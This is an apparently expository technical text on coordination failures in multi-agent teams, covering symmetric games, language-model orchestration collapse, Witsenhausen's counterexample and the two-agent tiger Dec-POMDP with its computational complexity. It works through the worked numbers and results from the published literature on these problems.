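A game by Tewolde and colleagues shows how respecting every symmetry can lower the players' payoff. Two players earn 10 if both pick red, 12 if both pick the same colour out of yellow, blue and green, and 0 otherwise. If they must treat the three better colours alike, choosing among them at random earns only 4 on average, so red is best. But training that starts with all four colours equally likely ends at 4, because the probability of red grows only if it starts above 2/7. Copies with the same weights can do better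 by sharing a default such as yellow, but agents from separate training runs might have different defaults.

Random exploration can itself disrupt learning when copies share one network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each agent's exploration changes the situation its neighbours face, which sends conflicting signals to the shared network. Beyond certain thresholds, cooperation collapses and the network barely distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

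### How far the theorems apply to trained agents

The proof of the first theorem requires that an agent be able to move a little probability onto any single action. Emmons and colleagues note that many policies with continuous actions can't do this. For example, a policy that draws a steering angle from a normal distribution can shift or widen the distribution but cannot add probability to one exact angle.

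The theorems also treat a policy as one random draw from a list of complete plans. Trained agents usually follow *behavioural* policies, which make a new random choice at each step. The two are equivalent for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, but not for one that forgets, such as the absent-minded driver of decision theory or a language-model agent that loses the earlier part of its context.

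It may also be impossible to check how close a trained policy is to a local optimum. Training adjusts the policy's weights, which usually changes many actions at once, so it can stall at a point where one copy could still improve the result by acting differently while the others act as before.

### Language-model teams that stop short

The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to act as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial case of trained orchestration it surveys. The orchestrator can use up to 100 sub-agents, but according to Kimi's announcement, a common failure is "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work itself.

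Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, call serial collapse "a local optimum" and describe how they trained the model to avoid it. They added a reward for launching sub-agents, and another for finished subtasks so that the orchestrator wouldn't launch many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. They gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training. They also measured a job's length by its slowest parallel branch, so three branches of 5, 5 and 20 steps counted as 20. On broad search tasks, the resulting team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

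The theorems above do not explain serial collapse. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the sub-agents unchanged, so there was just one learner. If a better way to delegate exists, the collapsed policy is not person-by-person optimal, because the orchestrator can adopt the better way alone.

Two agents that do share weights can also end up with one doing nearly all the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair in which one agent was prompted to plan and the other to carry out the reasoning. After training with an existing method, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or merely summarised its partner's messages. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

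Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns. Each turn of a correct solution therefore gets a weight of 1/2 if the solution takes two turns, but only 1/6 if it takes six. This favours short exchanges, and exchanges with a lazy agent tend to be short. The fault is in what the training rewards, so it could occur even if the true payoff had no poor equilibria. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

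A similar flaw can make the disadvantage of sharing one policy look larger than it is. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams of small Qwen3 models on mathematics and code, with either one policy for all roles or a separate policy for each. In one design, three agents solve a problem and a fourth combines their answers. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, this team peaked at 50.9% on mathematics with separate policies and 46.5% with a shared one.

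The role prompts serve as labels, so a flexible enough shared policy could in principle match the separate ones. Zeng and colleagues found that training gave too much weight to the short outputs of the agent that decides the final answer, so the agents that solve the problems learned slowly. After they corrected the weighting, the shared policy learned as fast as the separate policies, reached the same peak, and then declined as the separate ones had.

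## Witsenhausen's counterexample: two controllers stuck at a cost almost six times the best known

The two taxis choose at the same moment, so neither can learn from the other's choice. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which the second member of a team gets a noisy measurement of what the first has done. The problem has linear equations, normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost, a combination for which linear rules are usually best. Yet two controllers that take turns improving linear rules stay at a cost of 0.96 or more, while the best known pair of rules has a cost of about 0.167.

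### The problem

A starting value x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x₀ and moves it to a new value x₁, at a cost of 0.04(x₁ − x₀)². The second controller sees y = x₁ + w, where w is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and guesses x₁. The team's total cost is the cost of the move plus the squared error of the guess.

One simple plan is to leave x₀ alone. The second controller's best guess is then 25y/26, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. Another is to move every x₀ to zero. The second controller then always guesses correctly, but the expected cost of the moves is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

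Problems with these ingredients have linear solutions when there is a single controller that remembers everything it has seen. The same holds for Ho and Chu's partially nested teams, but this team is not partially nested, because the second controller never learns x₀ even though its observation depends on x₁. Control theorists call such an information structure *nonclassical*.

If the second controller could also see x₀, the cost would be zero, because the first could leave x₀ alone and the second could estimate it exactly. Because the second cannot see x₀, the first has a reason to pick values of x₁ that are easy to recognise through the noise. Its action then both changes the state and conveys information to the second controller, which *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) calls "the dual role of control". Acting partly to inform someone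 else is called *signalling*.

### Three linear pairs that neither controller can improve

Suppose the first controller sets x₁ = a·x₀ and the second guesses c·y.

Hold a fixed. Then x₁ has variance 25a² and the noise has variance 1. Since x₁ and y are jointly normal, the best guess of any kind is a multiple of y, with

c = 25a²/(25a² + 1).

Now hold c fixed. For a given x₀, the expected cost of moving to x₁ is

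0.04(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − c)²x₁² + c².

This is quadratic in x₁, and its minimum is at a multiple of x₀, with

a = 0.04/(0.04 + (1 − c)²).

Both steps allowed any reply, and the best reply to a linear rule is still linear. A pair of linear rules that satisfies both equations is therefore person-by-person optimal among all rules, including curved and stepped ones.

If a = c, both equations reduce to a² − a + 0.04 = 0, which gives a = 0.958 or a = 0.042. When a = 0.958, the first controller hardly moves x₀, and nearly all the cost comes from guessing errors. When a = 0.042, it nearly cancels x₀, and nearly all the cost comes from the moves. The expected moving cost is (1 − a)² and the expected guessing error is a. The total is therefore a² − a + 1, which is exactly 0.96 in both cases.

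A third solution, with a = 0.303 and c = 0.697, costs 1.18. This is worse than either simple plan, but neither controller can lower the cost alone. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that there are no other linear solutions at these parameters and that the two pairs costing 0.96 are the best linear ones.

Suppose the controllers start by leaving x₀ unchanged and then take turns improving their rules. The second chooses c = 0.962, the first then chooses a = 0.964, the second chooses c = 0.959, and both values soon settle at 0.958. If a starts below 0.303, both settle at 0.042 instead. Every further turn produces another linear rule.

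### Witsenhausen's two-level rule

Witsenhausen proposed instead moving every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative x₀ to −5. The average distance of x₀ from zero is 3.99, so the average squared move is 25 + 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99, or about 10.1. Multiplying this by 0.04 gives a moving cost of 0.404.

The second controller now only needs to work out the sign. If it guesses +5 when y is positive and −5 when y is negative, it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million attempts. Each mistake has a squared error of 100, so they add only 0.00003 to the expected cost.

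The team saves more than half the cost, but only if both controllers change their rules:

| Expected cost | Second guesses 0.958y | Second guesses +5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| First moves to 0.958x₀ | 0.960 | 10.54 |
| First moves to +5 or −5 | 1.366 | 0.404 |

As in the file-format game, changing only one controller doesn't help. If only the first changes, its moves add to the cost but the second doesn't use them, because it still treats y as a reading from a continuous range. If only the second changes, it guesses +5 or −5 for values that could be almost anywhere.

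Some much smaller joint changes would also help. Starting from the pair at 0.958, suppose the first controller adds a ripple of height 0.1 and period about 4.4 to its rule, which bunches the values of x₁ together slightly. Lu and Li (2026) prove an identity in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that gives the effect on the cost. If the second controller keeps its old rule, the ripple raises the cost by about 0.0002. The second controller's best reply is to add its own ripple, about 0.07 high. That ripple alone would raise the cost by about 0.0027, but the two together lower it by about 0.0025.

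The pair at 0.042 is harder to improve on. By the same identity, every sufficiently small change to the first controller's rule raises the cost, even if the second controller adjusts perfectly. Only a large joint change can lower it.

A numerical search can optimize the two controllers' rules together instead of in turn. For any fixed first rule, a formula gives the second controller's best reply, so candidates for the first rule can be compared by their cost when paired with that reply. The two-level rule then has a cost of 0.404, which is lower than 0.96.

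### From two levels to many

The levels +5 and −5 are farther from zero than they need to be. With +4 and −4, the moving cost falls to 0.363, and wrong guesses add about 0.002. According to Zhu and Başar, the best two-level rule has a cost of about 0.365.

More levels reduce the moving cost further. Suppose the first controller moves x₀ to the nearest multiple of 7, and the second guesses the multiple of 7 nearest to y. The average squared move is 7²/12, or 4.08, which adds 0.163 to the cost. The second controller guesses wrong when the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction, which happens 0.047% of the time. Each wrong guess has a squared error of 49, so these errors add 0.023 on average. The total cost is 0.186.

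Closer levels would reduce the cost of the moves but make mistakes more frequent. With a spacing of 6, the moves contribute 0.120 to the cost and the mistakes 0.097, for a total of 0.217.

| Rule | Moving | Guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave x₀ alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Move everything to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, a = 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Linear, a = 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
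| Linear, a = 0.303 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 1.182 |
| Two levels, +5 and −5 | 0.404 | 0.00003 | 0.404 |
| Multiples of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |

The steps should also slope slightly. If x₀ is 9 and the second controller guesses 7, the first controller does better to stop at 7.08 than at 7, because the last 0.08 of the move would add more cost than it would remove by reducing the guessing error. If the guess is constant across each step, the best slope is 1/26, which lowers the cost by about 0.006 when the levels are 7 apart.

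Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list how researchers brought the cost down. Deng and Ho reached 0.190 in 1999 with two steps on each side of zero. In 2001, Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli used neural networks to find sloped steps that cost 0.1701, and Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 with a hierarchical search. Li, Marden and Shamma lowered this to 0.16708 in 2009, and Karlsson and colleagues to 0.166925 in 2011. (The list gives 0.961852 for the best linear pair, slightly above the exact value of 0.96.)

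Mehmetoglu and colleagues reached 0.1669229. Their method starts with a single step on each side and assigns each x₀ to one of several sloping pieces at random. It gradually reduces the randomness, and at each stage it improves the assignment, the pieces and the second controller's guesses in turn. At certain points a piece splits in two and the rule gains a step. In the run they illustrate, the cost fell from 0.351 to 0.190, then 0.173, then 0.167. Reducing the randomness gradually helps the search avoid poor local optima, much as rewarding randomness did in the file-format game.

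The fifth step improved the cost only in the seventh decimal place. In 2017, Tseng and Tang used a local search to find a slightly better rule. The cost of 0.96 is therefore about 5.75 times the best known.

Without such added randomness, taking turns is a poor way to find these steps, even from a nonlinear start. If the second controller guesses only +5 or −5 and x₀ is 15, the first controller's best reply is to move x₀ to about 5.4. A third level near 15 would take much less control effort to reach, but it is useless until the second controller includes it among its guesses, and the second controller has no reason to do so while the first never uses it.

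### What is proved about the best rule

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists and that the first controller's optimal rule never decreases. In *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Wu and Verdú (2011) gave a shorter proof of existence and showed that, for a normal x₀, the optimal rule is strictly increasing and can't be made of flat or straight pieces. The stepped rules above are therefore approximations, though such rules can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that its results on approximating continuous problems with finite ones apply to Witsenhausen's problem.

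Wu and Verdú also explain why the problem is hard. They write the cost as the sum of two quantities that depend only on the distribution of x₁: how far it is from the distribution of x₀, and how hard x₁ is to guess through the noise. Because x₀ is normal, a normal distribution is the closest to it for a given variance, but it also makes x₁ the hardest to guess. Linear rules always make x₁ normal. The guessing error is a concave function of the distribution, so the problem lacks the convexity that Radner's theorem requires.

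Lu and Li determined exactly when linear rules are best. If the standard deviation of x₀ is at most 1/2, the optimal pair is always linear. Above 1/2, it is linear only if the cost function puts enough weight on squared moves. For a standard deviation of 5, that weight would have to be at least 3.92, about 98 times the 0.04 in Witsenhausen's example.

Below the boundary, the gain from a nonlinear rule may be very small. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 points there and improved on the best linear pair at only 39. They found no improvement at the 86 points above the boundary. The searches may have missed gains that come only from rare, extreme values of x₀.

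They also proved that, below the boundary, no optimal rule for the first controller is *tame*. Tame functions include anything built from a finite number of polynomial or exponential pieces. As x₀ grows, the ratio x₁/x₀ keeps oscillating between two different limits under an optimal rule, whereas under a tame rule it would approach a single limit. The infinite staircase of multiples of 7 can't be optimal either, because its ratio approaches 1.

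AI has not determined the optimal rule. Lu and Li used AI tools to expand their own arguments into detailed derivations and organise the paper. Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form solution is known.

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) turns the person-by-person conditions into two integral equations and offers a fixed-point theorem for the existence and uniqueness of a solution. In Witsenhausen's example, three pairs of linear rules satisfy both conditions, so a solution could be unique only within a restricted set of rules. Satisfying the conditions also does not guarantee a low cost.

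No exact solution is known, but a lower bound on the cost of any pair of rules limits how far a given pair can be from the optimum. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived such a bound in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*. They found numerically that the cost of using evenly spaced levels is never more than eight times this bound, however heavily moving is penalized and whatever the spread of x₀.

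The bound is often closer than that, and linear rules can do far worse than in the standard example. With a standard deviation of 500 and a weight of 0.0001 on the first controller's effort, the best linear pair has a cost of almost 1. Evenly spaced levels have a cost of 0.00089, and no pair of rules can have a cost below 0.00032. Mitter and Sahai had already shown that the ratio of the cost of linear rules to that of stepped rules has no upper limit.

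Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. Grover and colleagues point out that this result drops the assumption that x₀ and the noise are normal. It therefore does not show that the original example is intractable.

### Which features cause the trouble

Linear rules can be optimal even under a nonclassical information structure. As Lu and Li recount, Bansal and Başar proved that, for a family of related teams, linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost does contain such a product, because expanding the squared guessing error gives the term −2 × x₁ × guess.

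If the second controller had to guess x₀ instead of x₁, and the first were penalised for the size of its signal, by 0.04x₁², the best rules would be linear, even though the second controller would still see only x₁ plus noise. The first controller could not change x₀, so it could only report x₀ as well as possible. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller can change the value that the second has to guess and make it easier to recognise.

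The result also depends on judging rules by their average cost. Grover and colleagues describe work by Rotkowitz showing that linear rules are optimal, and easy to find, under a worst-case measure that assumes nothing about the sizes of x₀ and the noise. This led the control theorist John Doyle to ask whether the counterexample was relevant. Grover and colleagues reply that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is, and that a worst-case design gives up performance to guard against events that will not happen. They argue that even a simple limit on the size of the noise is enough for stepped rules to beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

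### Longer chains

Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a chain. In the version with three controllers, the first sees x₀ exactly and moves it. The second sees the result through noise and moves it again. The third estimates the final position from another noisy observation. Each move adds 0.04 times its square to the cost, and both noises have variance 1.

Their search over linear rules found three local minima. In one, the first controller nearly cancels x₀, and in another, the first two controllers leave it almost unchanged. Both have a cost of 0.958. In the third, which they call "relay", the first controller roughly halves x₀ and the second reduces the remainder further, for a cost of 0.901. All three are person-by-person optimal, because the best reply to linear teammates is also linear.

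Which one has the lowest cost depends on the variance of x₀. Cancelling is best below about 21.9, relaying between 21.9 and 28.2, and leaving x₀ alone above 28.2. The best rules change abruptly at each threshold. The old solution remains a local minimum well beyond the range where it is best, so controllers that make small improvements may keep using it after the variance leaves that range.

The controllers can do better without relaying. If the second controller does nothing, the first and third face the original two-controller problem and can use the stepped rules, at a cost of about 0.167. The best linear chain has a cost more than five times as high, even though it uses an extra controller.

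### Two copies of a model in the controllers' places

Copies of a model face a similar problem when one changes something that another later sees only in part. Suppose one copy cleans a data file, and another has to work from a truncated view of it. The first copy can help by using a few clearly different layouts, even if a layout tailored to each table would need less editing. But the extra editing is wasted unless the second copy expects those layouts, rather than treating every layout as equally likely.

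In Witsenhausen's problem, a developer could set up such a convention by giving both copies one instruction: "Round the number you see to the nearest multiple of 7." The first copy would move to its rounded number and the second would use its own as its guess, at a cost of 0.186. The two controllers in the linear pair also follow a single rule, but at a cost of 0.958, so sharing a rule can produce good or bad results.

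The two jobs still differ, so a copy has to know whether to make a move or a guess. A shared policy therefore normally needs a role label, which a prompt or a choice of tools can supply. With that label, one policy can contain two separate rules, such as sloped steps for the mover and a smooth curve for the guesser. Sharing a policy then adds no cost, and the team can reach the best known cost of 0.167.

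Most of the cost for copies stuck at 0.96 comes from being in the wrong equilibrium. Pooling all observations would bring the cost to zero, and the team optimum is at most 0.167, so local information accounts for at most 0.167 of the 0.96. The wrong equilibrium accounts for the rest, which is at least 0.793.

Unlike Witsenhausen's first controller, a language-model agent can often tell a second agent what it saw. If the second copy receives x₀ exactly, the first can leave x₀ unchanged and the cost is zero. A noisy or limited channel helps less. Grover and colleagues describe a result by Martins in which the second controller also receives a noisy message about x₀. For any fixed channel quality, nonlinear rules can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. A linear message mostly conveys the leading digits of x₀, which the second controller can already estimate from y. Similarly,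 a short handover note between copies helps little if it repeats what the recipient can see in the file.

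## The two-agent tiger problem: how hard it is to find the best joint policy

Witsenhausen's two controllers each act once. Most teams act many times, so each member must decide how to use everything it has observed so far. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced the model's best-known small example, the two-agent tiger problem.

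Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent listens or opens one of the doors. The agents cannot talk to each other. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears a clue about its position. Each clue is right 85% of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the next clues carry no information. An agent that was listening does not find out that the other opened a door.

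| What the agents do | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

A Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set of actions for each;
- a set of states, here "tiger left" and "tiger right", with a probability of starting in each;
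- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- the probability of each combination of observations;
- a reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a number of steps, T, called the horizon.

Each policy must now specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make. The agents know the whole model and can agree on their policies in advance, but after that each sees only its own observations. They aim to maximise the expected total reward.

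### Guessing what the other agent heard

Suppose each agent has heard one clue and opens the door that clue indicates. Their clues disagree 25.5% of the time, and they then open different doors and lose 100. They lose 12.2 on average by acting on one clue, compared with 2 for listening again.

After two matching clues, an agent is 97% sure where the tiger is. Suppose its partner also opens a door only after two matching clues. From the first agent's point of view, there is a 70% chance that the partner will open the door the first agent thinks is safe, a 25.5% chance that it will listen and a 4.4% chance that it will open the other door. Opening the door that seems safe therefore has an expected reward of 11.06, compared with 3.72 for listening.

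The partner's policy can matter more than the tiger's position. Suppose the partner will open the left door regardless of what it has heard. An agent that is 97% sure the tiger is behind that door should still open it too, because doing so has an expected reward of −47.9, compared with −97.7 for listening and −100 for opening the right door.

### The best policies for one to four steps

| Steps | Best policy for each agent | Expected total | If the agents pooled their clues |
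|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | Always listen | −4 | 10.82 |
| 3 | Listen twice, then open a door if both clues agree | 5.19 | 13.02 |
| 4 | Listen three times, then open a door if all three agree | 4.80 | 22.70 |

In the last two rows, the agent opens the door that its clues favour, and listens again if they disagree.

With three steps, the probability that an agent's two clues are both right is 72.25%, that they are split is 25.5%, and that they are both wrong is 2.25%. Both agents open the treasure door 52% of the time, which adds 10.44 to the expected total. When one opens it and the other listens, that adds another 3.32. The remaining cases subtract 4.57, mostly because the agents sometimes open different doors. The final step therefore adds 9.19 in total, and the two earlier steps subtract 4.

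The total is slightly lower for four steps than for three because the agents have to act at every step. Listening for a third clue subtracts 2 from the total but raises the value of the final step by only 1.61.

Pooling clues helps most when it lets the agents act sooner. After one step of listening, their two clues agree 74.5% of the time, and agents who pool them can then open the same door at once. With four steps, they can often open a door twice. Without pooling, the team scores 14.8 points less over two steps, 7.8 less over three and 17.9 less over four.

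Sharing one policy does not lower the best value at these horizons, because the best rule is the same for both agents, so they need no labels. The same holds for some longer horizons. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) lists a best value of 10.38 for six steps, which two agents can reach by running the three-step rule twice. Running the three-step rule once and then the four-step rule gives 9.99, the best value listed for seven steps. Unlike the taxis, agents in the tiger problem do best by opening the same door.

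### Counting the policies

These rules are short, but finding them by trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical. Over three steps, an agent can be in seven situations: it has heard nothing, one of two clues, or one of four pairs of clues. It chooses among three actions in each situation, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. Over T steps, an agent has 3^(2^T − 1) policies.

| Steps | Policies for each agent | Joint policies |
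|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies per second would take about five seconds to check them all for three steps and six and a half years for four. If both agents have to use the same policy, only about 14 million candidates remain for four steps, which would take 14 seconds to check. But a fifth step would raise the number of candidates to about 6 × 10¹⁴.

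### Improving one agent at a time

Nair and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, *joint equilibrium search*. It starts with a random policy for each agent, then replaces one agent's policy at a time with the best reply to the others until no replacement raises the expected total reward. Each replacement raises that total and the number of policies is finite, so the search always ends at a person-by-person optimum.

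Once the partner's policy is fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem. Its hidden state is the tiger's position together with the clues the partner has heard, because those clues determine what the partner will do. The agent can track the probability of each combination and work backwards from the last step to find its best reply. For three steps, exhaustive search for best replies took Nair and colleagues 318 seconds. Working backwards took too little time to measure for three steps, and 30 seconds for seven.

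The result can depend on the agents' starting policies. Suppose both agents start with the policy of always listening, which gives an expected total reward of −6 over three steps. The first agent's best reply is to open a door after two matching clues, which raises the total to −0.28. The second agent's best reply is then to do the same, which raises it to 5.19, the team optimum.

If both agents start with a policy of opening the left door at every step, they earn −15 per step on average, for a total of −45. Because one agent keeps opening a door, the tiger keeps moving and the other agent's clues are worthless. At each step, the other agent can expect −15 if it also opens the left door, −46 if it listens and −100 if it opens the right door. Neither agent can improve on −45 by changing only its own policy, so the search stops immediately, at an equilibrium more than 50 points worse than the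 best joint policy.

Nair and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a variant of the problem with no penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Over two steps, the best plan is for both agents to open that door both times without listening, for an expected total of 20. The search sometimes ended with both agents always listening, for a total of −4. An agent that opens a door based on one clue while its partner listens can expect −7.5, so neither has a reason to stop listening alone. Pooling the clues would not raise the optimum above 20, so the whole 24-point loss comes from reaching the worse equilibrium. Restarting the search from other random policies found the better one.

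(For the standard rewards, they give −6 as the global optimum over three steps. That cannot be right, since the rule in the table earns 5.19.)

Searches that make even smaller changes can get stuck more easily. Sinha and colleagues study agents with a few memory states instead of a full record of their clues. Their basic method changes one agent's rule at one time step at a time. In the tiger problem, it stayed at −2 per step, the value of always listening, for every horizon from 6 to 100. To open a door sensibly, an agent has to store an early clue and use it later. Changing only the rule for storing the clue or only the rule for using it brings no improvement.

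Sinha and colleagues made two changes. The first was to mix each new rule with the old one instead of replacing it completely, so that the agents keep visiting situations they would otherwise abandon. They also started with an objective that favours large rewards even if they are unlikely. It replaces the expected reward with

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × reward)],

and they gradually reduce λ to zero, which restores the ordinary average.

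They illustrate this with a game like the file-format game, in which two agents earn 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b and −10 if their choices differ. Suppose the partner chooses a 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so the agent chooses a and the pair ends up with 2. With λ = 1, the scores are 1.89 for a and 3.70 for b, so the agent chooses b and the pair ends up with 6.

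In the tiger problem with ten steps and two memory states, the full method reached a value of 13.76, compared with a best known value of 15.18. Mixing alone reached 8.42, and the optimistic objective alone stayed at −20.

### Why no fast method always works

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows, in the worst case, with the length of the problem's description. Four classes matter here:

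- *P* contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the length.
- *NP* contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- *PSPACE* contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- *NEXP* contains problems for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

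A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in 1985 that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even for teams that act only once. Map colouring is a simple example. Two agents each see the name of one randomly chosen country and must name one of three colours. They lose a point if they see the same country and name different colours, or if they see neighbouring countries and name the same colour. They can always avoid losing a point only if three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that is NP-complete.

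The problem becomes much harder with several steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that the multi-step problem is NEXP-complete for two agents, assuming that the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

Their proof replaces the map with a huge square grid. Each square needs a tile, and rules specify which types of tile may go side by side or one above the other. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals the coordinates of one to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a type of tile. The team loses a point if the agents:

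- name different tiles for the same square;
- name the wrong tile for the top left corner;
- name incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares.

The agents can avoid any risk of losing a point if and only if a valid tiling of the whole grid exists. A fast method for finding the best joint policy would therefore also decide whether a tiling exists, which is an NEXP-complete problem.

The problem is hard because its solution is much larger than its description. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares has over a million squares, but revealing two positions takes only 40 steps. The state only has to track whether the positions are equal or adjacent, rather than the positions themselves, and a few small counters can do this. A short description can therefore define a problem whose solution is a table with over a million entries.

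Requiring both agents to use the same policy does not make either problem easier. The agents must give the same answer when they see the same country or square, so any perfect pair of policies already uses a single colouring or tiling.

Bernstein and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP, because P and NEXP have been proven to be different. They add that an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, as the search through all tiger policies does.

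Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding an approximately optimal joint policy is also hard. The tiling problem shows why allowing a fixed margin of error may not make the problem easier. In the grid above, any particular pair of squares comes up about once in a trillion runs, so a policy with a single mistake would score almost perfectly. But if the penalty is multiplied by 2⁴⁰, even one such mistake lowers the average score by a full point. A method that always came within less than a point of the optimum would then reveal whether a tiling exists.

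### How communication and independence help

| Problem over several steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| A team that pools its observations for free | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |

A single agent can summarise everything it has heard as a *belief*, which is a probability for each state. In the tiger problem with pooled clues, this belief can be calculated from the number of "left" clues minus the number of "right" clues since the last door opened. Without pooling, the agents have no common belief, and each must consider every sequence of clues that its partner might have heard. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the absence of a "common belief state".

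The jump in difficulty occurs even when the agents' combined observations reveal the state, so hidden information about the state is not its main cause. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by taking a hard two-agent problem and adding a third agent that sees the complete state but has only one possible action. The problem remains just as hard because the third agent cannot tell the others anything.

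In 2002, Pynadath and Tambe proved in *Multiagent Teamwork* that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no messaging scheme beats sharing every observation. An agent that receives all the observations can work out which messages it would have received under any other scheme, so it can act as it would have under that scheme. The team can then act as one agent, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

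This result holds only if sending messages carries no penalty. If it does carry one, the team must also decide when a message is worth sending, and the general problem is still NEXP-complete. Messages between language-model agents take time and use up part of each recipient's limited context, so they don't meet this condition.

Independence between the agents' tasks can also make the best joint policy easier to find. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of problem whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. Some of these have independent transitions and observations, so no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or what it observes. They gave polynomial-time methods for two useful classes in which the agents try to reach goals. Adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered.

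Suppose two robots work in separate buildings, each always knows its own position, and only the reward connects their jobs. Each robot needs to remember only its current position, because its past positions add no information about its own future or the other robot's situation. With 100 positions and ten steps, its policy needs 1,000 entries, instead of about 10²⁰ for all possible histories. A computer can check such a policy quickly, so the problem is in NP.

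### What recent solvers can do

Exact and near-exact solvers do well on small problems. Sinha and colleagues compared their method, RS-CPI, with two leading ones. FB-HSVI, from 2016, searches for policies within a chosen margin of the optimum. PF-MAA*, from 2024, is faster but lacks that guarantee, though it does give an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. RS-CPI runs in polynomial time and used two memory states per agent here.

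| Tiger problem, steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 8.36 | 8.38 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| 20 | 28.75 | 29.12 | 27.63 |
| 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |

None of the values for 20 steps is optimal. RS-CPI reached 31.58 when each agent had three memory states, but running the six-step policies twice and then the eight-step policies once would earn 10.38 + 10.38 + 12.22 = 32.98.

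RS-CPI did better on a larger problem in which several rovers explore Mars. Over 100 steps it scored 252.63, compared with 249.92 for FB-HSVI and 234.06 for PF-MAA*.

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) introduces IDPP, a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable effects. It adapts joint equilibrium search, so it can also stop at a poor person-by-person optimum.

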